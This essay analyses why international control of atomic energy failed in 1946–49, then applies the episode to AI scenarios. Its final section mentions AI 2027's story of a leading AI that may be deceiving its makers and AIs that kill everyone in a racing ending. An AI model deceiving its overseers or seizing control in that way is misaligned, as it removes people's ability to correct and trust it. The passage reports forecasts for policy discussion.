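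Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947. The Security Council neither accepted nor rejected the report, and in March it asked the commission for another. The second report came out on 11 September 1947. In the third, on 17 May 1948, the commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The Council took up this report on 16 June 1948, according to the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The United States now wanted the commission to suspend its work. The delegate of Soviet Ukraine called this an attempt to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons, according to another UN Security Council record. On 22 June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports, casting the formal veto that people had expected since the abstentions eighteen months earlier.

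The General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 on 4 November 1948 and asked six countries to look for any basis for agreement. They were still working on this when Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in September 1949. A month later, according to the chronology on ICAAD's website, they reported fundamental differences, with the majority powers putting world security above sovereignty and the Soviet Union putting sovereignty first. That was the majority's view, and Soviet diplomats would have said that the United States put its atomic monopoly first. The talks stopped in November 1949, and the Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

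### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. If he had already decided to have one, no American proposal in 1946 could have succeeded. Holloway reads the documents this way. He thinks Stalin and Molotov followed the UN talks closely to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. For this they needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan, whether or not they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely for much of their account of Soviet policy, likewise describe Stalin as confident of catching up and seemingly unafraid of the bomb or an arms race. In their account, he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract secrets from the Americans.

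Gromyko agreed forty years later, saying he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is limited evidence of what Stalin thought in 1946, since Gromyko was speaking decades later about a policy he had helped to defend. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This could mean that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever Truman did, or that he built one partly because he thought the American offer was empty.

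The crash programme alone doesn't settle the question, because a government can build a weapon and still be willing to trade it away. The United States also went on making bombs throughout the talks. In his cables of November 1946, Stalin approved permanent international inspection, at least as a phrase in a resolution. No one found out how much inspection he would have allowed in practice, because the negotiators never got as far as how many inspectors there would be or where they could go. Still, Stalin made his largest commitment to the programme before he had seen any American plan, and nothing in the cables suggests that he considered slowing it during the talks. This explanation has more evidence behind it than any other single one, even though the Soviet record is much thinner than the American one.

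### American reluctance

The historians of American atomic policy Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein hold the United States more responsible for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on Herken's work, report that many senior Americans supported international control weakly or not at all. With American armies going home, some saw the bomb as the only way to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Others believed that even a brief monopoly gave the United States diplomatic leverage. Most thought the country could stay ahead in an arms race and weren't looking more than about ten years into the future. General Groves held that the United States could give up the bomb only after the world had enforceably outlawed war, which he did not expect.

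Support for international control also shifted with events. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took it up late in 1945 after finding that the bomb was not winning him concessions from the Soviet Union. Baruch and his advisers were committed only to an agreement that required no substantial compromise from the United States, and they gave up on control when they couldn't get one. After the December vote, Truman wrote in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* that acceptance by ten to nothing was "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", even though the Soviet Union had just declined to vote for it.

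However, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report does seem to have been a sincere proposal, and the American government did offer to give up its nuclear monopoly. An insincere government could have proposed something safer. American reluctance also explains the failure only if a more willing United States could have persuaded Stalin to agree. That reluctance matters most for how the offer looked to Soviet officials, who had to judge whether the Americans would ever carry out the last stage.

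### Who discloses first

Wallace's objection about the two cards can be put as a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the Soviet government has to disclose its uranium deposits and atomic research before the United States gives up anything. If the United States then carries out its side, international control works, which is worth 10 to the Soviet government. If the United States takes the information and withdraws, the Soviet government gets −6, because American bomber crews now know where its mines and laboratories are. If the Soviet government refuses the plan and builds its own bomb, it gets 4.

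Let *p* be the chance, in the Soviet government's judgement, that the United States will complete the plan. Accepting is worth 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, and the government accepts only if this is more than 4:

10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 4, so 16*p* > 10, so *p* > 0.625.

The Soviet government would have had to put the chance of American completion above 62.5%. It is hard to believe that anyone in Moscow put it that high in the summer of 1946, while the United States was testing atomic bombs at Bikini.

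Better stages can reduce the trust that a plan requires, but they can't remove the need for it. If the two sides disclosed a little at a time, each waiting for the other, an American withdrawal would harm the Soviet government less, which might change the −6 to, say, −2. The condition would then be 12*p* > 6, so *p* would have to be above 50%. Even if withdrawal did no harm, *p* would have to be above 40%, because the government would give up a bomb worth 4 by accepting.

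The value Stalin placed on having his own bomb matters more. If he valued it at 8 instead of 4, he would need to be 87.5% sure of the Americans under the original stages, and 80% sure even if he could withdraw without loss. If he valued it at 10 or more, he would refuse at any *p*. So anyone who thinks fairer stages would have saved the talks has to believe that Stalin put a fairly low value on having a bomb.

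Stages could also have raised *p* itself. A country that gives up something valuable at the start has less to gain from walking out later, so its partner has more reason to believe it will stay. Bush and Groves had earlier suggested that the United States store its bomb material as bars, open to inspection, which would have been a modest step of this kind. The Gromyko Plan would have put the American government in the position that Wallace said the Soviet government was in, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months and hope that the Soviet Union then opened its territory.

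American officials had not yet worked out their own position on stages when Wallace wrote his letter. At a meeting in August 1946, recorded in the State Department's atomic energy files, one of Baruch's aides was still asking for the military's views, for a presentation the commission might want within three or four weeks. Groves pointed out that people were using the word "stages" in two senses. Some meant the steps by which control of atomic weapons would come into force, and others meant moving on from controlling atomic weapons to controlling other kinds. Baruch told the meeting that Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages. A sequence that reassured Moscow by giving up more at the start would have needed their support.

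### Inspection in a closed country

The calculation above assumes that disclosure harms the country that discloses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this harm explains why governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, and two countries could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for it. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a country can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in, and fear of cheating does not explain why countries so often refuse inspections.

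Their answer is the transparency-security trade-off. Inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also tends to reveal other things, such as where a country's forces are and how weak they may be. The inspecting country could use this knowledge to attack, or to arm more effectively. An agreement therefore needs inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

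The model has two countries. A does the monitoring, and B might secretly arm. In each period B can pay a cost *k* to try for a new weapon, and it succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*. An agreement saves both countries the costs of arming and conflict, and *S* stands for this saving. A can offer B up to the whole of *S*, in the form of better terms on whatever they are quarrelling about, as a reward for not arming. *W* is what B could expect if it had the weapon, *V* is what it would get if A caught it and ended the agreement, and *δ*, a number below 1, discounts the future. B will not cheat in secret if

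*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*).

The left side is the reward that B could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapon becomes known or because A detects a failed attempt. The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating, minus the cost. Raising *τ* increases the left side, so B will comply once detection reaches some minimum level. That minimum is higher if B can build the weapon quickly or if the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power.

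The security requirement sets a maximum for *τ*. As *τ* rises, A gains more from attacking B or arming against it, and beyond some point A would rather do that than keep the agreement. B knows this, so it will not open itself further. An agreement is possible only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. For example, if the United States needed an 80% chance of detecting a Soviet bomb project, and the Soviet Union could not safely allow inspection that gave more than a 50% chance, even skilful diplomats could not make a deal.

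Surprisingly, in the model, some agreement would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, no matter how tempting the weapon was. A strong temptation to cheat prevents agreement only when the inspection needed to deter it is itself dangerous.

Several features of 1946 made the trade-off severe. The aim was to have no national bombs, and Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more. The peaceful uses of atomic industry resembled the military ones. The United States had no satellites and knew little about what went on inside the Soviet Union, so it could not check compliance from outside. The Soviet state also kept almost everything about itself secret, including how badly the war had damaged it. Inspectors reveal little about a country with a free press and privately owned factories,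 because much of what they see is already public. Stalin treated the locations of mines, railways and factories as military secrets, as he did both of Wallace's cards. American bombers would have needed those locations in a war.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed banning whole activities, which would have reduced the inspection needed at a reactor or factory. But the plan would also have exposed more of the Soviet Union to outsiders, because the Authority's geologists would have had to survey the whole country and its engineers would have lived and worked there. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their existence.

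The best evidence for the argument comes from later cases. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s even though, as investigators later established, it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. The superpowers' later agreements also fit the argument. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which each side could count with its own satellites, and in 1987 they agreed to on-site inspection of a class of missiles after both had come to see the risk as mild. These cases don't prove what would have happened in 1946, but they show that a government can refuse inspection even when it has no violation to hide.

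Two things about 1946 fit the model less well: Soviet policy on inspection moved toward an agreement, and the Americans were not much interested. In December Gromyko accepted that inspectors should make their day-to-day decisions by majority, without a veto. The Soviet Union later submitted a control plan that included inspection. According to a record in the National Library of New Zealand, its delegate Andrei Vyshinsky complained in the Assembly that the majority then decided that inspection was not really so important and that international ownership was needed as well. His complaint was unfair in one respect, since the Americans had been saying since March 1946 that inspection was not enough. Even so, the two governments never negotiated over how much inspection would satisfy one without endangering the other, which is the question the model is about.

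The model also assumes that A rewards B for staying unarmed. The United States offered the Soviet Union shared atomic energy and protection from an arms race, but no concessions in their main disputes, which were over Germany, Iran and Eastern Europe. A government that wanted a bomb to strengthen its position in those disputes would have had little reason to accept Baruch's offer, even if inspection had been harmless.

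### The veto

Many people at the time thought the veto was the main obstacle to agreement. Kihss called it "the only major item of divergence" in the final report. If he was right, the talks broke down over a clause of little practical value, and Baruch wasted six months fighting for it.

But Gromyko's objections on 30 December included the demand that a ban on atomic weapons come first, which would have meant American disarmament before international control was in place. That demand alone would have prevented agreement, even if Baruch had dropped the veto clause the day before. Kihss also overstated the agreement on everything else. Gromyko had asked to reopen the American proposals item by item, and the Soviet Union never accepted international ownership of its mines and plants.

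The dispute over the veto also reflected a real problem. The Soviet Union was in a small minority at the UN, as the votes of 10 to 0 and 40 to 6 showed. An Authority that owned uranium mines and power plants inside Soviet territory, and made decisions by majority vote, would have been controlled by countries friendly to the United States. Vyshinsky called the scheme an international trust that the Americans would dominate through a majority "on which they could always count". Even if Baruch had given up the clause on punishment, he would still have had to address this problem. No one on the American side proposed a way of running the Authority that a permanent minority could trust.

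### Domestic politics and the choice of Baruch

Truman chose Baruch in March 1946 because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Truman also gave him the power to make policy, which put him above both the State Department and the experts who had just finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Baruch brought in friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy. Truman soon regretted the appointment, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

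A dispute within the United States also hurt the chances of an agreement. From the end of the war until August 1946, Congress fought over whether the armed forces or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Republicans and conservatives mostly sided with the armed forces, and this alliance carried over into opposition to international control. Bernstein notes that atomic scientists, the keenest supporters of international control, spent far more effort in 1946 on the domestic law than on examining the American plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think the two debates might have divided people less if they had not happened at the same time.

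This explains more about how the talks were conducted than about why they failed. Acheson or Lilienthal would probably have been more flexible about the veto. But either man would still have needed a treaty that could win a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and the senators who cared most insisted on stages that let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. The features that troubled Moscow most, early disclosure of raw materials and international ownership, were already in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report before Baruch revised it.

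### Could it have gone otherwise?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, and that clearer or better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented it. Removing any one cause would have left others in place. Without the veto dispute, the Soviet Union would still have wanted American disarmament first. A different negotiator would still have faced the problem of the stages. Fairer stages would not have ended Stalin's crash programme or his objection to foreigners travelling around the country. Even if Stalin had been open to a deal, the American administration had stopped hoping for one by the middle of 1946.

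The test is less decisive than it looks, because the causes were connected. American behaviour made Stalin less likely to trust the offer, and Soviet behaviour in Iran and Eastern Europe made Americans keener to hold on to the bomb. Removing one cause early enough might have weakened several others. Zaidi and Dafoe allow for this when they list the circumstances in which control might have succeeded, but they regard all of them as remote from what happened:

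- The Soviet Union settles for a junior position in the world.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, either because the Soviet Union expands less or because the United States minds less.
- They are equal in both atomic and conventional forces, so that a balanced bargain is easier to find.
- Policymakers look much further ahead, or fear an arms race far more than they did.
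- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

Forcing the Soviet Union to stop its atomic bomb program would have meant control by one country, whereas the UN talks were about international control. The United States and the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity a quarter of a century later, when each had thousands of warheads, and this led them to limit their weapons rather than abolish them.

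Among the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe discuss, Vladislav Zubok comes closest to describing a missed chance. He has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". No one in Washington could have taken that chance, but it implies that the obstacle was partly Stalin himself and not only the position of the two countries. In Williams's more hopeful account for the Carnegie Endowment, abolition briefly seemed within reach in 1946, but the account is a better guide to the mood of the time than to what Stalin was prepared to sign.

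An earlier approach to the Soviet Union might have had a better chance. Bohr wanted to make one in 1944, before the bomb existed and before Stalin had started his crash programme. Soviet spies were already reporting on the Manhattan Project, so an approach would have told Stalin little, but it would have come from an ally rather than a rival with a finished weapon. Truman's secretary of the interior thought the moment had passed soon after Hiroshima. In a letter in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*, he regretted that the United States had not gone to friendly nations immediately after using the bomb, and wrote that the situation was getting worse. He proposed that American, British and Soviet scientists meet to work out technical controls and mutual inspection before any larger conference. Such a meeting might at least have shown how much inspection Soviet officials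 could tolerate, which the commission's 82 meetings in 1946 did not. But Stalin was hostile to foreign inspectors before the bomb existed, and there is no sign that he would have sent scientists with permission to agree to anything.

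## How much did the American monopoly and the alarm of 1945 make possible?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about 49 months, from the Trinity test in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. For most of that time it had very few. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists nine for 1946, the year of the Baruch Plan. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but both sources show about ten bombs during the talks and large numbers only near the end of the monopoly.

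| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Hardly anyone knew how small the stockpile was. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in January 1946 a committee of American war planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. None of the bases in the plan had the pits that crews needed to load an atomic bomb into an aircraft. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him the real number. Even in 1949, Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

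This secrecy made the monopoly look stronger than it was. It also meant the United States had something to hide from inspectors, so both countries faced the transparency-security trade-off, though the Soviet Union had more to lose.

### How long officials expected the monopoly to last

In September 1944 Bush and Conant estimated that the American lead would last three or four years, which was at the low end of the estimates. Bush had so little faith in secrecy that by October he was openly working on rules for biological weapons as a trial run for rules on the bomb, according to *Biological Warfare* (2012). In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, put the American lead in production plants at three to ten years, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record Robert Patterson,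 Stimson's successor as secretary of war, telling colleagues that October that the scientists all expected the secret to last five to fifteen years.

The CIA and its predecessor took over the question in 1946. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the agency's journal, describes how its analysts narrowed their range over the next three years and moved further from the right answer.

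| Date of estimate | Source | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Three or four years |
| June 1945 | Interim Committee | Three to ten years |
| October 1945 | Scientists, according to Patterson | Five to fifteen years |
| From November 1945 | Groves | Usually twenty years |
| October 1946 | Intelligence analysts | A bomb between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
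| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same, five days before the Soviet test |

Bush and Conant predicted a slightly early date for the Soviet bomb, and the Interim Committee's range included the right date. Everyone else in the table predicted too late a date. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 only "remotely possible".

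Groves thought Soviet industry was too backward. In 1948 he wrote that the country used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils, and called this "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". But Zaidi and Dafoe credit the researcher Carl Shulman with a rough calculation that the whole Manhattan Project cost about a fourteenth of Soviet national output in 1946, so a government willing to spend that much could afford to copy it.

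Other officials found Groves hard to contradict because he controlled the information. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could get good uranium fairly soon, but Manhattan Project secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point widely. Groves also kept one of his main reasons for confidence to himself because he considered it a state secret.

### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

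The United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy rights to uranium and thorium around the world. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves's staff researched more than fifty countries for the Trust, going through tens of thousands of documents. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the ore from Shinkolobwe, a very rich mine in the Congo.

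On 3 December 1945 Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. The museum makes the much stronger claim that this was 97% of the world's ore. Groves estimated that the group had only 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost didn't matter, with the rest in Russia and Argentina. He considered complete control of the world's uranium impossible. But he called Russian resources "far inferior" and thought they would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

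Stalin was willing to disregard them. Soviet miners worked ore that often contained only 1 or 2% uranium, while the best ore available to the Americans contained at least 50%. More ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and by 1948 the Soviet programme had enough for industrial production. Soviet geologists had also started early. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces their work to a radium mine that prospectors discovered in Central Asia at the end of the nineteenth century.

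The shortage of rich ore probably slowed the Soviet programme, but it badly misled American analysts. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day. Such calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and no other use could explain so much of it. By mid-January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States then made three to five tons of calcium a year.

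In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors under construction. But they also believed, from geological surveys made before the war, that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore for a project of that size. In effect, they let this old guess overrule good evidence of what factories were using, and decided that the Soviet Union had at most a very small pilot reactor. In a July 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive, analysts cited signs of a finished Soviet plant for extracting plutonium, but allowed that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract.

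While the United States was proposing at the UN to put the world's uranium under the Atomic Development Authority, it was secretly buying as much uranium as it could. Serious negotiations might have exposed the buying programme.

### What the bomb failed to win

Some American officials hoped to trade knowledge of the bomb for Soviet concessions. Stimson kept changing what he wanted in return. In December 1944 he wanted a "real quid pro quo", such as a more liberal Soviet government. In June 1945 he thought a settlement in Eastern Europe might be enough, or an agreement on international control. By September he had stopped seeking such concessions and proposed that the Soviet Union refrain from building a bomb while the West shared the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promised not to use its own bombs.

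Byrnes at first expected more from the monopoly. But at the meeting with Patterson on 23 October, eleven weeks after Hiroshima, he explained that the United States could not recognise the governments of Romania and Bulgaria because its representatives there had trouble getting information or even getting around. Oppenheimer had recently urged Byrnes to open talks with Stalin without delay. Byrnes had asked him whether full inspection was possible in the Soviet Union under such conditions, and Oppenheimer had conceded that the situation was pretty bad.

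A weapon helps in a dispute only if the other side believes its owner might use it over that dispute. It was hard to believe that the United States would destroy Moscow over the government of Romania. Wu concludes that the bomb was too powerful to use to influence the shifts of power in those years. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary all became Communist people's republics while the American monopoly lasted.

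The monopoly may still have prevented some things, above all a Soviet attack on Western Europe. That is difficult to test, and American military leaders of the late 1940s generally thought that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war anyway. Even if the bomb did deter an attack, making a rival open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb programme is much harder.

### Proposals for an ultimatum or a preventive war

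A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. During the monopoly a number of Americans and Britons, including the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to threaten or start one to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The political scientist James Burnham, in a 1947 book, called for subversion to bring down the Soviet state, and air strikes on military targets if that failed. George Eliot, a well-known military analyst, made the most direct proposal to use a unilateral advantage to impose international control. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), he proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

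Scholars still argue about what Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and famous pacifist, advocated in this debate. Someone who heard one of his speeches recalled him concluding that the United States had to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons before it acquired the bomb. The philosopher David Blitz, in a 2002 article on which Zaidi and Dafoe draw, presents Russell's position as a threat of war, made as part of a larger plan for world peace. In a 1959 BBC interview, Russell accepted that he had advocated preventive war and said that nobody can make such a threat without being ready for the other side to call the bluff. His answer makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, since it suggests that he wanted Stalin to give way but was prepared for war if Stalin did not.

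No American government adopted any of these proposals. One reason was that the United States could not be sure of winning such a war, or even of stopping the Soviet bomb. It had few bombs until 1948, did not know where many of the Soviet atomic facilities were, and had sent most of its army home. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilisation. By Zaidi and Dafoe's admittedly crude estimate, the Soviet Union would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Millions of Soviet citizens would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in US-allied countries.

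The American public was also tired of war, and some officials thought that an unprovoked attack would betray American principles. Others expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union without an attack. Few officials felt any urgency, and some were so confident of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, by which time the monopoly was gone.

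The United States never had a good chance of forcing an agreement. It had too few bombs while the UN was discussing control, and by the time it had a sizeable stockpile, its monopoly was almost over.

### How alarmed people were

Many Americans were frightened after Hiroshima. At a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 28 November, Senator Richard Russell of Georgia said that thousands of people across the country were "living in tremendous fear" of atomic energy. Groves, who was testifying, tried to calm some of these fears. He denied that the bombs had left any radioactivity in Hiroshima or Nagasaki and told the senators that doctors described death from radiation as "very pleasant". He also shocked a public hearing that autumn by remarking that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties.

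Fear of the bomb did not necessarily make people want international control. In surveys in September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, even though 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. In polls the following month, only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67% wanted Britain, Russia, France, the United States, China and other countries to agree that "atomic bombs should never be used as a war weapon". That wording described a promise and did not mention inspectors, an international owner for uranium mines or the loss of American bombs, so it was closer to Gromyko's proposal of June 1946 than to Baruch's.

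By October 1947 about 60% of Americans believed the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity. Their error was about as large as Groves's, but in the opposite direction. In another poll that year, a majority thought atomic bombs made war less likely, and a majority was also willing to start an atomic war. People with these views might be anxious about the Soviet Union and still see the American bomb as protection.

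Scientists did the most to turn fear into support for international control. Between October and December 1945, about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby, and they gave interviews, radio talks and public lectures. They warned that other countries could build a bomb within a few years. They had less influence on policymakers. After meeting Oppenheimer in October, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy, though the State Department still made him a consultant in January 1946.

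The General Assembly created the UN commission only 171 days after Hiroshima. This was very fast for diplomacy, and it is the best evidence that the shock of the bomb opened a window. But the governments had agreed only to set up a commission, which Stalin could accept without fearing the bomb. Alarm was strong among scientists and much of the American public, but the two governments that had to reach an agreement did not share it.

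### What weakened the alarm

In February 1946 American newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic information in Canada and the United States. Some historians suspect that Groves leaked the story, and others suspect the FBI. The reports strengthened the campaign for military control of atomic energy at home, and Truman would not back civilian control while the scandal lasted. Even some scientists became less outspoken in favour of international control after hearing rumours that a congressional committee was about to investigate the Oak Ridge laboratory for security threats.

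The scandal did so much damage because many people believed in an "atomic secret", a piece of information that would let any country build a bomb. If such a secret existed, sharing information with an international body would be reckless. Scientists tried to correct this belief, with limited success. Groves encouraged it, although in August 1945 he had supported publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project made the bomb. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

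Relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse at the same time. In early March 1946 the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and many in Washington concluded that it would expand wherever it could. Americans now had to worry about the Soviet Union as well as the bomb, and for those who feared the Soviet Union more, the bomb was a reason to feel safer.

The two atomic tests at Bikini in July 1946 gave observers a confusing impression of the bomb. The navy and the army air forces wanted to find out what atomic bombs did to warships, and they invited reporters and foreign observers. The first bomb missed its aiming point and sank only five of the dozens of ships in the lagoon, so many observers thought it an anticlimax. The second, which the navy exploded under water, contaminated most of the target fleet with radioactivity, a more serious danger but one much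 harder to see. Abroad, the tests made the American offer look less sincere, as Wallace warned Truman that month. They also used up two bombs, and the United States had about ten at the end of the year.

### Did the monopoly and the alarm help each other?

The monopoly gave the United States something to offer, and the alarm helped persuade its government to offer it. Within a year of Hiroshima, an American delegate had proposed giving up the country's most powerful weapon, which is hard to imagine without both the monopoly and the alarm.

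In other ways, the monopoly and the alarm worked against each other. Public pressure led Truman to commit the United States to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks this weakened Truman's bargaining position. Confidence that the monopoly would last a long time also made American officials less willing to give it up.

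A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that confidence could matter. Suppose that a year of monopoly is worth 1 to the American government, a year of arms race costs it 2, and international control is worth 0. An official who looks ten years ahead and expects the monopoly to last *m* of those years values keeping the bomb at

*m* − 2(10 − *m*) = 3*m* − 20.

This is positive only if *m* is more than about 6.7. An official who accepted Bush and Conant's estimate of at most four years would get −8 and prefer control. One who accepted Groves's estimate would count on ten full years of monopoly, get 10, and prefer to keep the bomb. For an official in mid-1946 who expected a Soviet bomb in mid-1953, *m* would be 7, just enough to favour keeping the American bomb.

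Officials divided roughly along these lines. Bush, Conant and many of the scientists expected a short monopoly and supported international control, while Groves expected a long one and wanted to keep making bombs. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that in late 1945 he told the Senate committee the United States should continue until there was a workable international policy, with inspectors who could go "into every man's house". Officials' policy preferences may also have shaped their forecasts, since those who wanted to keep the bomb had a reason to believe that nobody else would soon have one.

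Correctly estimating the length of the American monopoly would not have been enough to produce an agreement. Oppenheimer never believed the monopoly would last long, but by the middle of 1947 he had lost faith in Soviet intentions and asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible information about Soviet progress might also have prompted a preventive American attack, and that officials felt less pressure to consider one because they thought they had plenty of time.

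## How do AI scenarios use the idea of a brief window for global control?

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946 was weaker than it looked, and the American and Soviet governments, which both had to agree to international control, did not share the public's alarm. Some AI scenarios describe a similar episode with a stronger lead, in which one country is so far ahead that it can set terms for the others. Others describe one with greater alarm, in which rival governments are frightened enough to slow down together.

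### Offering a deal from a position of strength

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if one AI project gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The project might form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. He compares this with the position of the United States between 1945 and 1949. In theory, he writes, the country could have built up its nuclear arsenal and used it, or threatened to use it, against any rival atomic programme. It could also have bargained with its bombs for a strong international government that held a nuclear monopoly. He describes the Baruch Plan as a version of this gentler option, and thinks Stalin rejected the plan because the other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

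Bostrom noted that human leaders have reasons not to press a lead like this. They dislike risk, are unsure how strong their position is, and have trouble coordinating their own side. The American government of 1946 fits this description, with about ten bombs and little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were. Those limits also make it a doubtful example of a decisive advantage, and Bostrom wrote only that the United States may have had one or been in a position to get one. He expected a superintelligent AI to have fewer reasons than a government to hold back.

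Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based policy advice on this idea in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence by about the end of the decade. He doubted that a treaty between evenly matched rivals would hold, because a lead of a few months could be decisive and each side would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead. He wanted the United States and its allies to get so far ahead that China could see it had lost, and only then offer a deal. The allies would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He modeled the deal on nuclear arrangements that came after the Baruch Plan of 1946, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

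Baruch reasoned similarly when he said that America could get what it wanted if it insisted. The Soviet Union responded to its weak position by continuing its crash programme. Aschenbrenner's deal would also require China to trust the United States, because nothing would force the United States to keep its promise of non-interference once it had superintelligence and China did not. The weaker China's position, the more it would have to rely on American good faith, which Soviet officials refused to do in 1946.

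### The treaty in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a scenario, in April 2025. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal-affairs outlet, that at each point he and his co-authors wrote down what they thought would most probably happen next. In it, AI companies automate their own research in 2027, which sets off an intelligence explosion, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing until their AIs kill everyone.

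In the other, news leaks that the leading American company's AI may be deceiving its makers. The committee in charge narrowly votes to slow down. The company returns to older, more transparent systems and uses them to build a superintelligence it can control. By the summer of 2028, the United States has the better AI. It and China sign a treaty to end their arms race and replace their AIs with new ones that cannot break the treaty. The new AIs run on special chips that can run nothing else. The two countries swap the old chips for the new ones in stages, so that neither gains an advantage partway through.

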